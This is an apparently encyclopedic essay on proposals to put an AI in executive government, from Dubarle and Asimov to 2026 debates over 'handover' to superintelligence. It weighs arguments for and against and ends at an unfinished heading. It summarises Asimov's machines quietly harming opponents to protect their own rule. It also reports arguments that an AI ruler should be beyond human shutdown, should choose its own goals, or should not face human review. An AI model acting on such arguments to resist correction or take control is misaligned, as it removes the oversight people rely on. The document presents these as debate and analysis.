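# Proposals for an AI President: The Case for Handing Executive Government to a Machine, and the Case Against

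## What it would mean for an AI to hold executive office

An AI president is an AI system that holds the top executive office of a state, so that its decisions bind the government as a human president's or prime minister's would. The executive is the branch of government that carries out laws, commands the armed forces and runs the administration. A system that only advises a human officeholder is not an AI president, however much the human relies on it.

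The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. A French friar described a "machine to govern" in a newspaper in 1948, Isaac Asimov was writing stories about robot politicians around the same time, and in 2016 a small campaign proposed IBM's Watson for US president. In 2026 the subject returned as a dispute over handover, the deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI systems. "Handoverism" is the view that this could or should happen. Its supporters have in mind superintelligences, AI systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

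### The office

The word "president" covers two jobs. A head of state represents the country, and a head of government runs it. *Non-Executive Presidents in Parliamentary Democracies* (Bulmer 2017) describes how most parliamentary systems give these jobs to different people. The president of Germany, India or Italy receives ambassadors, signs treaties and promulgates laws, usually with little or no freedom to refuse, and has a few reserve powers for emergencies, such as dissolving a parliament that cannot form a government. The prime minister (in Germany, the chancellor) appoints and dismisses ministers, sets policy, and directs the civil service and the armed forces. Elsewhere one person does both jobs. International IDEA's *Electing Presidents in Presidential and Semi-Presidential Democracies* (2021) gives Kenya, the Philippines and the United States as examples, and distinguishes them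 from France, Romania and Tunisia, where an active president shares power with a prime minister.

Proposals for an AI president concern the head of government, or an American-style office that combines head of government and head of state. A machine that only signed whatever parliament sent it would need no intelligence. But the combined office also includes symbolic duties, and Bulmer argues that the presence of a ceremonial president can strengthen the legitimacy of what a partisan government does. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well.

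The working half of the job is easiest to see at the start. *Becoming Prime Minister* (Haddon 2019), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes a new British prime minister's first days. Civil servants brief the prime minister on urgent decisions, intelligence and the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. Foreign leaders start to call; Barack Obama reached David Cameron within half an hour of Cameron's arrival. The prime minister also has to name deputies who would decide what to do in a nuclear strike if he or she could not.

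A new prime minister then appoints a Cabinet, generally filling up to six posts on the first day and the rest on the second. Haddon calls this choice the prime minister's greatest power. Much of the work is bargaining, because people can refuse the posts they are offered. In January 2018 several of Theresa May's ministers refused the jobs she had planned for them, and one, Justine Greening, left the government. Much of the rest is guessing who will get on with whom. Tony Blair put Harriet Harman and Frank Field in the same department in 1997 and came to regret it.

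The prime minister sets priorities partly in public, through the legislative programme, and partly through signals that only insiders read, such as which Cabinet committees he or she chooses to chair. The prime minister is also the main arbiter when departments disagree over policy. Some decisions have been waiting since before the election campaign and can't be delayed further, and crises arise for which nobody has prepared a briefing, so the prime minister often has to decide before the facts are known. All of this work involves negotiating with other governments, the devolved nations and the party.

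The chief executive also answers for what he or she does. Members of Parliament question the British prime minister every week that the House of Commons sits, and a prime minister who loses the confidence of the Commons can lose the job. Voters elect presidents on the American model for fixed terms, and, as OpenStax's *Democracies* explains, these presidents do not depend on the legislature for their power. Both arrangements make leaders accountable, meaning that they must explain their decisions to people who can punish or remove them.

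### Degrees of handover

An AI's role in government could range from drafting a minister's letters to commanding the army. *The AI president* (Al Lily, 2024) classifies the possibilities by the AI's level of responsibility, the voting system, and whether the AI's decisions are binding. It uses these criteria to derive several types of AI leader, including the AI President, the AI Dictator, the AI Minister and the AI Consultant.

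An AI's level of responsibility is how much of the government it runs. Albania has an example toward the lower end. In September 2025, its government appointed an AI system named Diella to the cabinet, with public procurement as its only portfolio and the task of fighting corruption there. *Is 2026 the year machines start to take the top roles*, an article from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes Diella's executive power as symbolic.

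The voting system matters because an elected president and an unelected dictator could run exactly the same departments. In one odd case, an AI company bought Sensay Island in the Philippines to found what it hopes will be the first AI-governed nation. Nesta reports that the company plans a council of 17 AI agents modelled on historical figures, with Nelson Mandela at justice and Florence Nightingale at health. The agents will cast the votes on island policy.

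An AI's title does not determine whether its decisions are binding. A British boarding school gave an AI system named Abigail the title of principal headteacher, but its role is to advise the human headmaster, who can ignore it. Conversely, an AI that is officially only an adviser has binding power in practice if an official signs every recommendation unread. This happens because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

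Two older terms, epistocracy and algocracy, overlap with these categories. Epistocracy is rule by those who know most. The proposed rulers are usually educated humans, but anyone who wants a machine in office because it knows more than politicians is making an epistocratic argument. Algocracy is government in which algorithms make the binding decisions. It requires neither a president nor great intelligence. A country where simple scoring formulas determined who got benefits, bail and visas would be close to an algocracy, even with humans in every office.

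### How an AI system gets its aims

A human politician comes to office with aims already formed. Developers have to put them into a machine, and with present-day systems they do so indirectly. (To speak of a machine's "aims" here is shorthand for the results that its behaviour tends towards. It implies nothing about whether the machine wants anything.)

The general-purpose systems that people now have in mind are mostly built around large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers that take in text and produce more of it. Developers train a network by running an enormous body of writing through it and adjusting the numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all the words w in the text. That sum is the system's first objective, meaning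 the quantity or standard that developers train or instruct a system to pursue. It has nothing to do with good government, and a network at this stage will continue a tyrant's speech as readily as a democrat's.

Next, the developers train the system on rewards. The system produces answers, something scores them, and further adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are often based on the judgments of human raters, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Since people can't rate millions of answers, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number r, and a common method sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developers then train the main system to raise its average r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.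 For tasks with checkable results, the score can come from the check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Developers may also write principles of conduct and have a model grade answers against them, which replaces some of the human rating.

In all these versions, the adjustment depends only on the score, which is a proxy for the real goal. A rater's approval stands in for a true and useful answer, as a survey score might stand in for a nation's happiness.

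Finally, an AI's conduct depends on the instructions it receives in use. The company or office that deploys a system usually places standing text ahead of every exchange, setting out the system's role, limits and current task. Changing this text can produce quite different conduct without changing the trained model. An AI in executive office would therefore draw its aims from the writing it was trained on, from whoever designed its rewards and principles, and from whoever wrote its current instructions. These sources may involve different people and may conflict.

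Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend for it. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew a helpful distinction in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). A builder can give a learning machine a preference, which makes some behaviour likelier but leaves other behaviour possible, or a constraint, which fixes the behaviour permanently. In his example, a chess machine that has to learn the rules may "change without notice" into one that does something else entirely, while a machine with the rules built in can go on learning tactics and still play chess. The reward training described above produces preferences in Wiener's sense, so a constraint on an AI president would have to come from somewhere else, such as separate software that blocks any military order without a human countersignature.

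### Where the idea came from

Wiener had been thinking about machines in government because of a review of his book *Cybernetics*. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, published the review in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, two months after the book appeared, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the machine to govern"). Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a historical study of the article, points out that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France.

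Dubarle argued, in the full text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), that a machine might gather data on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how events would probably unfold. He asked why such an apparatus should not cover every political decision of a state, or of the planet. Human affairs allow only probabilities, but the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already worked with probabilities. A machine could also choose the best move in principle, since machines could play chess and government resembles the many-player games that the mathematician John von Neumann had studied. With such a machine, the state would be the shrewdest player in every game. Everyone else would have to choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need to use violence.

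Wiener's English version, the one most readers know, may obscure what the machine works from, which it gives as "quantities which it is possible to measure". Dubarle's French, "des mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", reads more naturally as the measures a government could take, and Triclot also summarizes the model as including the effects of policy. On that reading, from the start the machine was weighing decisions as well as forecasting.

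Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon. The volume of data was one obstacle, but a worse one was that the rules of the human game change, sometimes very fast, as players react to the results. The Gallup poll had just got Harry Truman's election wrong. Dubarle thought predictions could be made stable only if most people were either unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them or willing to leave decisions to a privileged few. The "statistical happiness of the masses" might then rest on deliberate injustice, in a world "worse than hell for every clear mind". By September 1950 he was less alarmed. In a passage from the review *Esprit* that Triclot quotes, he said that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

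Wiener quoted the review at length but thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought the Cold War powers were already close to governing this way, with their strategists working from game theory. He also warned that people should hand over their conduct to a machine only after examining the laws of its action and finding its principles acceptable. A machine that cannot learn will follow instructions completely literally, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" that grants a father's wish for money through the death of his son, while one that learns need not decide as its owners would have.

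Asimov explored the same questions in fiction. In "Evidence" (1946), a lawyer named Stephen Byerley runs for mayor while his opponent insists that he is a robot, which would bar him from office. Asimov's robots cannot harm a human being, so when Byerley punches a heckler, the public takes him for a man and elects him. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who vouched for him, later tells him she is sorry, because a robot would make an ideal ruler, incapable of cruelty or injustice. She adds that the heckler might have been a robot too. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley heads a world government, and four Machines manage its regional economies. The Machines begin making small errors, which turn out to hurt people who oppose them. Calvin concludes that the Machines have extended the rule against harming a human to cover humanity as a whole, and are quietly protecting their own position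 for humanity's sake. Byerley remains in office, but the Machines effectively govern.

The first well-known attempt to put a real system forward was partly a joke. The candidate was Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In February 2016, insideHPC's *Watson for President Foundation Explores AI as Commander-in-Chief* reported that a "Watson 2016 Foundation" wanted it to run for president of the United States. A news story, *Step aside Trump*, named the man behind the site as Aaron Siegel, an advocate for AI, and Popular Science called the campaign fan-made. The foundation praised Watson's ability to make "informed and transparent decisions", though its site also said that Watson could "advise the best options", which describes an adviser's role rather than a president's. The platform, as R&D World listed it, included single-payer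 health care, free university education, legal recreational drugs and a shift to renewable electricity. Inverse's *IBM's Watson Supercomputer Will Not Be Running for President in 2016* observed that people had chosen those policies and that there was no way to know whether Watson would have arrived at them. IBM had no part in the campaign and said Watson would not run.

Most visitors who voted in the site's poll liked the idea. insideHPC wondered how many of them would let Watson be their doctor without supervision. In 2017, the journalist Joshua Davis made the case for an AI president in *Wired*, and Futurism illustrated its article on the news, *Could an AI Ever Be Elected President?*, with the foundation's campaign picture.

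## The case for electing an AI president

Davis's article appeared in *Wired* in May 2017. He wrote it partly in jest, but he defended the argument in earnest afterwards, and other magazines took it up within the month. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human leaders govern badly, because ego drives them and information swamps them.
2. Machines already beat human experts at hard tasks, such as playing the board game Go and diagnosing melanoma.
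3. People can give a machine an end goal and leave it to find the means.
4. Therefore AIs will come to judge better than most politicians.

In a podcast interview discussed in Financial Sense's *Would You Elect Watson for President?*, Davis said, "The time is coming when AIs will have better judgment than most politicians," but added that "we're obviously not there yet".

He said in the interview that people mostly choose candidates by their looks, their hairstyle or the way they talk, and that the personalities they elect then drag politics into scandal. Electing an AI would not entirely solve this problem, since a party could win votes by giving its AI a pleasant face and voice. Futurism made the point about ego more clearly in its response to the article. It argued that an AI could decide without anger, resentment or impulse, and that it would have no money in any business, so it could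 settle climate policy without favouring one source of energy. Chen (2015) had already argued in *Machine Ruling* that people decide on too little information, because nobody can remember everything they have learned or know everything that bears on a decision.

When Davis wrote, Google's Go program had just won 60 games in a row against leading players. Davis cared more about how it won than about the score, because it played in ways that Go players had never seen. He saw this as the kind of creative, strategic thinking that people want in a leader. He also cited a network that researchers had recently trained on thousands of images, which identified skin cancers better than a group of doctors did. Finally, he imagined that an AI president in 2003 would have read decades of reports on Saddam Hussein and concluded that invading Iraq was a bad idea. The Iraq example is a guess about a machine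 that did not exist, and neither Go nor dermatology is much like governing. Still, AI systems now match or beat experts at far more kinds of work than they did in 2017, so the general claim about machine skill is easier to defend today.

The premise about end goals is less certain in Davis's own account. According to InsideHook's *Campaign to Elect an A.I. President in the United States* (2017), he also cited experts who expect algorithms to develop core beliefs that guide their moral choices. A machine that develops its own core beliefs is choosing some of its own end goals. Davis's two designs for an AI president would keep that choice with the voters.

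### Two ways to build the candidate

In one design, each party builds an AI that has "promised to enact the party's platform", and voters choose between, for example, a Democratic machine and a Republican one. In the other, people vote "on a laundry list of issues", and developers build a single AI that follows the popular will on each.

The party-platform AI would change politics less. Parties would still write the programme and voters would still choose between whole platforms, but the winner could not drop its promises after the election, as human presidents often do. Financial Sense asks readers whether they would prefer a human from a party they oppose or an AI built to achieve the policies they like. That comparison favours the AI, and a choice between a human and an AI from the same party would show much more about how far voters trust the machine. Platforms also tend to be vague where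 the party is divided, because parties write them to hold coalitions together, and they cannot cover unforeseen events. The machine would need some way to fill these gaps.

With an issue-list AI, parties might disappear. The presidency would become a policy platform written by majority vote, which Davis thought "could be a purer form of democracy". Someone who likes one party's taxes and the other's environmental policy could vote for both. But whoever chose the issues and worded the questions would gain a good deal of power.

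HuffPost's *Will we at some point in the future elect an artificial intelligence* raises a third possibility, an "Abraham Lincoln 2.0" that copies the way Lincoln made decisions. Voters would elect it for its character, much as they elect presidents now, and trust it to choose goals as well as how to pursue them. Lincoln left no views on nuclear weapons or Medicare, so the developers would have to decide what his style of judgment implied about them.

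### Trustee or delegate

Political theorists distinguish a trustee, whom voters elect to use his or her own judgment, from a delegate, who does what the voters want. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he gave it up to follow their opinion. An AI built from a list of majority votes looks like a pure delegate. It would have no authority to tell voters they were wrong, and a president's judgment is often most useful when they are.

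Steve Vanderheiden, a political scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, raised this objection in 2016 to a proposal much like Davis's. Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president that year, wanted citizens to approve or reject specific policies by online vote. Nordrum, in *AI for President* (IEEE Spectrum, 2016), asked several experts about the plan. Vanderheiden said it would replace trustees, who have some freedom from shifting public opinion, with delegates who must answer to it continuously. He feared the "knee jerk and anonymous" reactions seen in other online communication. Melody Brown Burkins of Dartmouth College added that deciding by majority vote alone can badly hurt minorities.

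The best reply is that voters could vote on the list once per term, as they now vote for a president, instead of instructing the machine continuously. The AI would pursue the listed ends as a delegate, but as a trustee it would be free to choose the means and ignore the polls until the next election. Davis's proposal replaces only the president, so minorities would keep their current protection if the legislature and the courts remained in place.

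This answers the worry about knee-jerk reactions, but majorities can also give instructions that no machine could carry out. Suppose the budget is in balance and three equal groups of voters answer three questions:

| Voters | Cut taxes? | Keep spending as it is? | Keep the budget balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

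Each group's answers are consistent. Group A accepts a deficit, Group B accepts spending cuts, and Group C gives up the tax cut. Yet majorities have voted for lower taxes, the same spending and a balanced budget, a combination that is impossible unless the economy grows enough. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. The AI would have to disobey one of the three majorities, and choosing which one is a trustee's job. So the issue-list AI would not be a pure delegate that simply enacts the popular will. A party platform avoids the problem only if the party has made the trade-offs itself.

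The objection also shows a tension in Davis's argument. He wants an AI in office because he thinks it would judge better than politicians do, but its judgment matters less the more closely it has to follow voters' opinions. If voters give it more freedom, they again have to trust a leader.

A more recent version of the issue-list idea drops the list. In the description of his August 2026 podcast episode *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026) asks whether people will have personal AI agents that know their strongest political opinions, making direct democracy possible on a large scale. He also asks whether today's listeners' grandchildren will vote for a human at all, or for a system that can find patterns in vast amounts of data and simulate millions of possible futures. Personal agents would represent the citizens and might make a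 president unnecessary, while the system that simulates futures would be a trustee with unusual powers of foresight.

The personal agents would make Vanderheiden's problem worse if they voted every day, though they might also spare citizens the work of studying every bill. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compares a similar possibility to Multivac, the computer in Asimov's story "Franchise" that works out a whole election from its interview with one voter. Voting is imperfect and its result depends on the procedure, so a machine that captured people's preferences in more detail might seem more democratic. But the paper argues that political legitimacy also requires informed consent, which citizens can give only if they understand the rules by which power changes hands. Few people could follow a model's inference about what they would have wanted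 the way anyone can follow a count of ballots, even if the inference was right.

### Who would let the machine rule

Advocates of AI in government differ widely in how much power they would give it. Chen, an engineer at Northeastern University in China, goes furthest. His "machine ruling" covers all of governance, including "determining objectives" and "determining ethics", and aims at the long-term prosperity and happiness of the human race. Besides the familiar concerns about human greed, fear and short-sightedness, he offers some more unusual reasons. He argues that a human manager can supervise only a few dozen people, so governments need layers of officials, each of whom can discriminate or abuse power. A machine could deal with everyone directly. Engineers can also copy a machine's memory into its successor, so its experience would not be lost as a human leader's is at death.

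In Chen's proposed system, phones, cameras and sensors send information to data centres, where "strategy agents" make policy, each in a field such as environmental protection. "Action agents" carry it out. Every citizen has a "resource agent" that plans their day and tracks and supervises them for compliance. A separate module checks the agents' output against a store of ethics and goals and can shut down any agent that departs from them, while a simulator tests policies before they take effect. Humans create the first agents and fill the store of ethics and goals. The system then takes over, creating and destroying agents by itself.

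Chen's system would rule people, since it would set a country's objectives and its citizens' daily schedules, though he calls the machines tools that "assist" people. His design includes no election, and his list of technical challenges includes both data storage and how to arrive at "correct" ethics and goals. In 2015 he expected machine ruling to enter daily life gradually over the next five to twenty years.

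Istvan also wanted machines to rule eventually, but through elections. "Historically, one of the big problems with leaders is that they are selfish mammals," he told Newsweek in 2016, after challenging IBM's Watson to a debate, which IBM declined. He said an AI president could be truly altruistic and not swayed by lobbyists or special interests. He predicted that AI candidates would compete for the presidency in 2020, though they wouldn't yet be good enough to do the job, and that by 2028 they might be suitable. *Will we ever see a robot in the White House?* (Myers, 2016), published on the World Economic Forum's website, publicized the forecast, but no field of AI candidates appeared in 2020.

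Istvan told IEEE Spectrum's viewers that running things by algorithms "would probably be healthier" than running them by people's preferences, yet his online votes would have given those preferences more force than they have now. He tried to combine the two approaches by suggesting that citizens vote on the algorithms themselves, which would be open to inspection and follow a utilitarian moral code. Jennifer Jarratt, a futurist whom Nordrum consulted, doubted that a public that struggles to understand government policy could pick the best algorithm. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, worried that a government that followed such algorithms would find its historical mistakes "impossible to escape", because the algorithms find patterns in the past and extend them.

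Mark Waser, who worked on ethical systems for machines at the Digital Wisdom Group, supported AI leadership but rejected the usual argument for it, that machines would lead better because they have no vanity, desire for revenge or sex drive. Pellissier (2015), who interviewed him, had made that argument in *Should Politicians be Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* Waser replied that an advanced AI would need emotions, or something close to them. Because its time and computing power would be limited, it would have to rely on trained rules of thumb in an emergency, as people do. In his view, a state that makes a system cautious in an unfamiliar place, or aggressive when something threatens its goals, functions as an emotion, and a drive for self-improvement would likewise give the system an ego.

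According to Waser, human leaders go wrong when they let one of these rules override a more important one, usually by putting a selfish or short-term rule ahead of the community's interests. An AI would be a better leader only if it could tell which rule should come first and act on it. He thought it should be able to turn off its ego and its drive to gather resources while in public office, which people cannot do. But it would lack the moral sense that evolution has given humans, and he had spent seven years designing a programmable substitute. He also expected this work to improve human leaders by clarifying the structure of moral arguments.

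### Who would only consult it

Politico ran a feature in 2017 by Michael Linhorst on the supporters of a robot president, whom Rantt's *Hail The The Machine Overlord-In-Chief?* describes as a small, loosely affiliated group. According to Rantt, the idea appeals because a machine could weigh trillions of data points and a thousand possible outcomes without tribalism or self-interest. Rantt replies that a machine without prejudices can still reproduce them. If police arrest black Americans for marijuana more often than white Americans who use it as much, an AI trained on arrest records will predict more drug use among black defendants. Rantt would therefore keep AI as an adviser and leave the final decision to humans, who are fallible but at least know that their data may be bad.

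Some enthusiasts have retreated to the same position. An article on The Next Web concedes that a robot president is "probably infeasible" and suggests adding transparent AI systems to the existing government to check facts and analyse policy debates as they happen.

There is also a moral argument for consultation. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan, an American philosopher who defends epistocracy, proposed a "competence principle", which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent or bad-faith decisions. The principle applies to officials' methods as well as their efforts. If engineers built an ethically robust AI system that demonstrably made better political decisions than people do, an official who refused to look at its recommendations would resemble a doctor who refused to order a reliable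 test. Once such a system existed, governments would have a moral duty to consult it and take its recommendations seriously, but no duty to obey it.

It is hard to show that the system's decisions are better, because most large political decisions happen only once and people who want different things will disagree about which outcome was best. The duty depends on showing that the machine chose better than the politicians, so there is no duty where nobody can tell whether it chose well. A defender of the duty can answer that nobody can show harm in those cases either, but a lack of proven harm is not enough to create the duty.

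Consultation might not last. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how companies that would prefer to keep human employees may have to replace them with cheaper and better AI systems because their competitors have done so, and how military rivalry could push states to do the same. If AI systems became better than people at running regulatory programmes, the Federal Reserve or the distribution of welfare benefits, a government that kept humans in those jobs would be accepting worse results to keep people involved. AI systems could take over much of the executive this way before one ever ran for president.

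### What the conclusion depends on

The argument depends most on its premise about end goals. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in Go, and a biopsy can settle whether a mole was cancerous, but elections are about what a president's goals should be. Rantt points out that there is no correct answer to whether an AI managing the economy should aim for low inflation, growth in output, higher median incomes or less volatility. Until someone chooses a goal, "better judgment" has no definite meaning, and the machine's skill at other tasks is no evidence of it. Letting voters or parties choose, as Davis's designs do, is a reasonable but partial answer, because their choice may be vague or contradictory.

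Better judgment would not by itself entitle a machine to office. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) places AI government in a long line of schemes, from Plato's philosopher-kings to central economic planning, that assume whoever sees more will govern better. An AI may well detect errors that people miss, but that doesn't settle which errors a society should act on. People have settled that over centuries through law, institutions and custom. A machine's training also gives it biases of its own about what to notice. This is a serious problem for Chen, whose machines rule because of what they know, but less serious for Davis, whose AI would have to win an election. Its right to rule would come from the votes, and its superior judgment would only be a reason to vote for it.

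Davis still has to explain why an AI with such good judgment should not simply advise a human president, and for that he needs the claim about ego. A good adviser would be enough if leaders failed only because they knew too little, but a vain or self-interested leader can ignore good advice. Waser's example was Bill Clinton, who, he said, knew which rules should come first but "wasn't able to follow them". An adviser could not have helped Clinton by telling him what he already knew. Giving the office to a machine would solve that problem only if engineers could build one that reliably acts on what it knows. Waser was describing a design goal when he said in 2015 that an AI "should be able to" switch off its ego in office.

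## The case for handing government to a superintelligence

Waser was hoping for a machine that could rule well. In October 2026 the American blogger Scott Alexander took such a machine as given and asked what people should do with it. His essay "Against Against Handover", on his blog Astral Codex Ten, answers critics of handover. According to *AI* (Parekh 2026), the first part of a newsletter series on handoverism, Alexander separates two ideas that these critics tend to run together:

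- Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if it tramples on human interests.
- Handoverism holds that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best.

Alexander finds handoverism plausible. Almost everyone in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm, rejects successionism, though it has a few defenders. In her essay "The Silicon Man", Ginevra Davis suggests that humanity's purpose may be to create its successors. She calls humans a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls the position uncommon, but she has overheard people in San Francisco say they could accept all humans disappearing if something better replaced them.

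Successionists and handoverists could support the same government, with the same AI in charge. They would disagree if the AI's interests conflicted with those of humans. A successionist would let the AI's interests prevail, while a handoverist would say that its developers had failed to align it.

### The president as a public servant

People who favour handover often argue by analogy with self-driving cars, as Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all.

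The same reasoning applies to government if the state is a provider of services. Citizens need defence, courts, a stable currency and help in disasters, and they employ officials to supply them. On this view, a president is just the most senior public servant. People don't mind machines sorting the mail as long as the letters arrive, and the public has no better reason to insist on a human president than on a human mail sorter, so it should employ whichever does the job better, a person or a machine.

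Supporters also argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Brennan's competence principle led only to a duty to consult such a system. Handoverists go further because they expect a much wider gap in competence between the machine and the official.

### Alexander's five proposals

Alexander describes five versions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh places them in that order on a scale that begins with today's human government. The first four names allude to familiar kinds of government. The accounts of those four below are inferred from the names, so Alexander's details may differ.

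Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the programme of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic in 1923. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and returned power to civilians after each coup. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave daily government to elected humans and step in only when they threatened the constitution. The AI would have the final say on what counts as a threat, and this would give it considerable power over the decisions otherwise left to humans.

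President Claude, named after the AI system made by the American company Anthropic, is the only one of the five that is plainly an AI president. It would make the decisions a president makes now. Humans would keep the legislature and the courts, and could vote the AI out if the office kept its fixed term. This is close to what Joshua Davis proposed in 2017, but with a much more capable AI.

A Parliament of Angels suggests many AIs that would debate and vote, making laws as well as carrying them out. The name alludes to James Madison's remark in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that if angels governed men, "neither external nor internal controls on government would be necessary". Humans might keep the right to choose which people or values each AI represents. The AIs could also catch one another's mistakes, but not mistakes they shared because the same developers had trained them in the same way.

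A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does nothing else. An AI on this model would control the police and the army, and humans would run everything else, including schools and hospitals. It would govern less than President Claude, yet it ranks surprisingly near the top of the scale. One likely reason is that the AI would have to be unbeatable. If its job includes stopping anyone from starting a nuclear war or building a rival superintelligence, humans can't be free to switch it off whenever they like.

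The proposal called God is the one that other writers quote. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests giving it the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". (Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, has "universe" instead of "world".) Teslo tentatively thinks that Alexander favours this version. Humans would first decide whether the AI was aligned and whether to give it the prompt. After that, the AI would decide everything, including what to aim for, and humans would make only the decisions it left to them. There could be many of these, since an aligned AI might conclude that people are happier running their own towns.

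The argument from public services supports President Claude much better than it supports God. A passenger in a self-driving car still says where to go, and a customer can change to another provider. God would choose the government's goals itself, and nobody could dismiss it. To justify God, a handoverist must also argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at choosing goals for people.

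### What the argument assumes

Davis's 2017 argument required an AI with better judgment than most politicians. Alexander's case makes two much stronger assumptions: that people have solved alignment, and that the AI is so far ahead that no human could catch up.

Human oversight can make a more capable AI's decisions worse. Suppose a government often has to choose between two options, one of which is better. The AI picks the better one 99 times in 100, and a minister picks it 80 times in 100. If the minister reviews every decision and overrules the AI whenever they disagree, the minister's choice always prevails and the success rate falls to 80 in 100. If the minister always gives way, the review makes no difference. Review helps only if the minister can recognise the AI's rare mistakes, which gets harder as the AI gets further ahead. The same problem arises if the AI is only an adviser.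 In *Rule by AI*, an interview with Claude, Koenfucius (2026) asks why anyone who had solved alignment would stop at advising politicians, with all their biases and self-interest.

A human veto still protects against an AI that is not really aligned, but Alexander's first assumption removes that reason for keeping one. The case for handover therefore depends heavily on how sure people would have to be that the AI is aligned. Let q be the probability that it is misaligned, G the gain over human government if it is aligned, and L the loss if it isn't. Handover is a good bet only if (1 − q)G > qL, or q < G / (G + L). If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, people would have to be more than 99 percent sure. The loss could be even larger, because everyone could die.

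Alexander's condition is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could. AIs might be easier to check than politicians. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, suggests that others might trust AIs more because they can inspect an AI's source code. A commenter replies that this fits an older picture of AI. Developers now grow systems through training instead of constructing them, and a system can't read its own billions of numbers, just as people can't read their own neurons. The reply is right about present systems, but a handoverist can say that solving alignment would include learning to read them.

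Davis's AI took its goals from a party platform or a list of votes, but a superintelligence might not need either. In the Koenfucius interview, Claude's first requirement for an AI ruler is that it know every relevant fact, including what people want. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect on moral philosophy. The handover would come only once the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested.

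An AI that can change its own values is attractive because people have often been wrong about morality. A superintelligence that locked in the majority opinion of 1800 would have kept slavery, and today's opinions probably include mistakes that later generations will find as obvious. But an AI that changes its values may abandon the goals people intended it to have, which is a failure of alignment as usually defined. Testing it before the handover would show how it reasoned at the time, but people would have to trust that they would approve of its later conclusions. Alexander's God raises the same difficulty, since it would also choose its own direction.

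### The resigned version

Many people who expect a handover do not want one. Teslo begins her essay with an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He could see no other future for humanity after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. It was still much better, he said, than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". His argument has three steps:

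1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. Once it exists, humans will not be able to keep control for long.
3. An aligned AI that people have chosen to put in charge is better than a misaligned one that takes over.

Someone can accept all three without believing that politicians are vain or that a state is like a postal service. Anyone who accepts them expects some AI to take control even if people don't hand over government. People then have less to lose by handing over, and more to gain, than if human government could continue, so they could reasonably go ahead with much weaker evidence that the AI was aligned.

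The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of this reasoning but not its first step. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is "deeply unwanted and not a good solution" but have no better one. He thinks the alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would soon collapse. For example, a country that kept humans in charge of superintelligent systems would have to hold those systems back while its rivals let theirs act at machine speed, and it would face constant pressure to give up human control. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligent AI, though he would welcome a better one.

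The resigned version is therefore strongest against people who want to build superintelligence and also keep humans in charge of it. It has much less force against anyone who thinks governments could stop the building. The employee believes they can't, but that is a political forecast, and his technical expertise has little bearing on it. Believing the forecast may also help make it true. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who observes that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations have done well for decades by betting on machines. Whatever their original goals, roon says, these organisations end up hastening the machines' future. Teslo has met people in San Francisco who want some outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

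### The Culture

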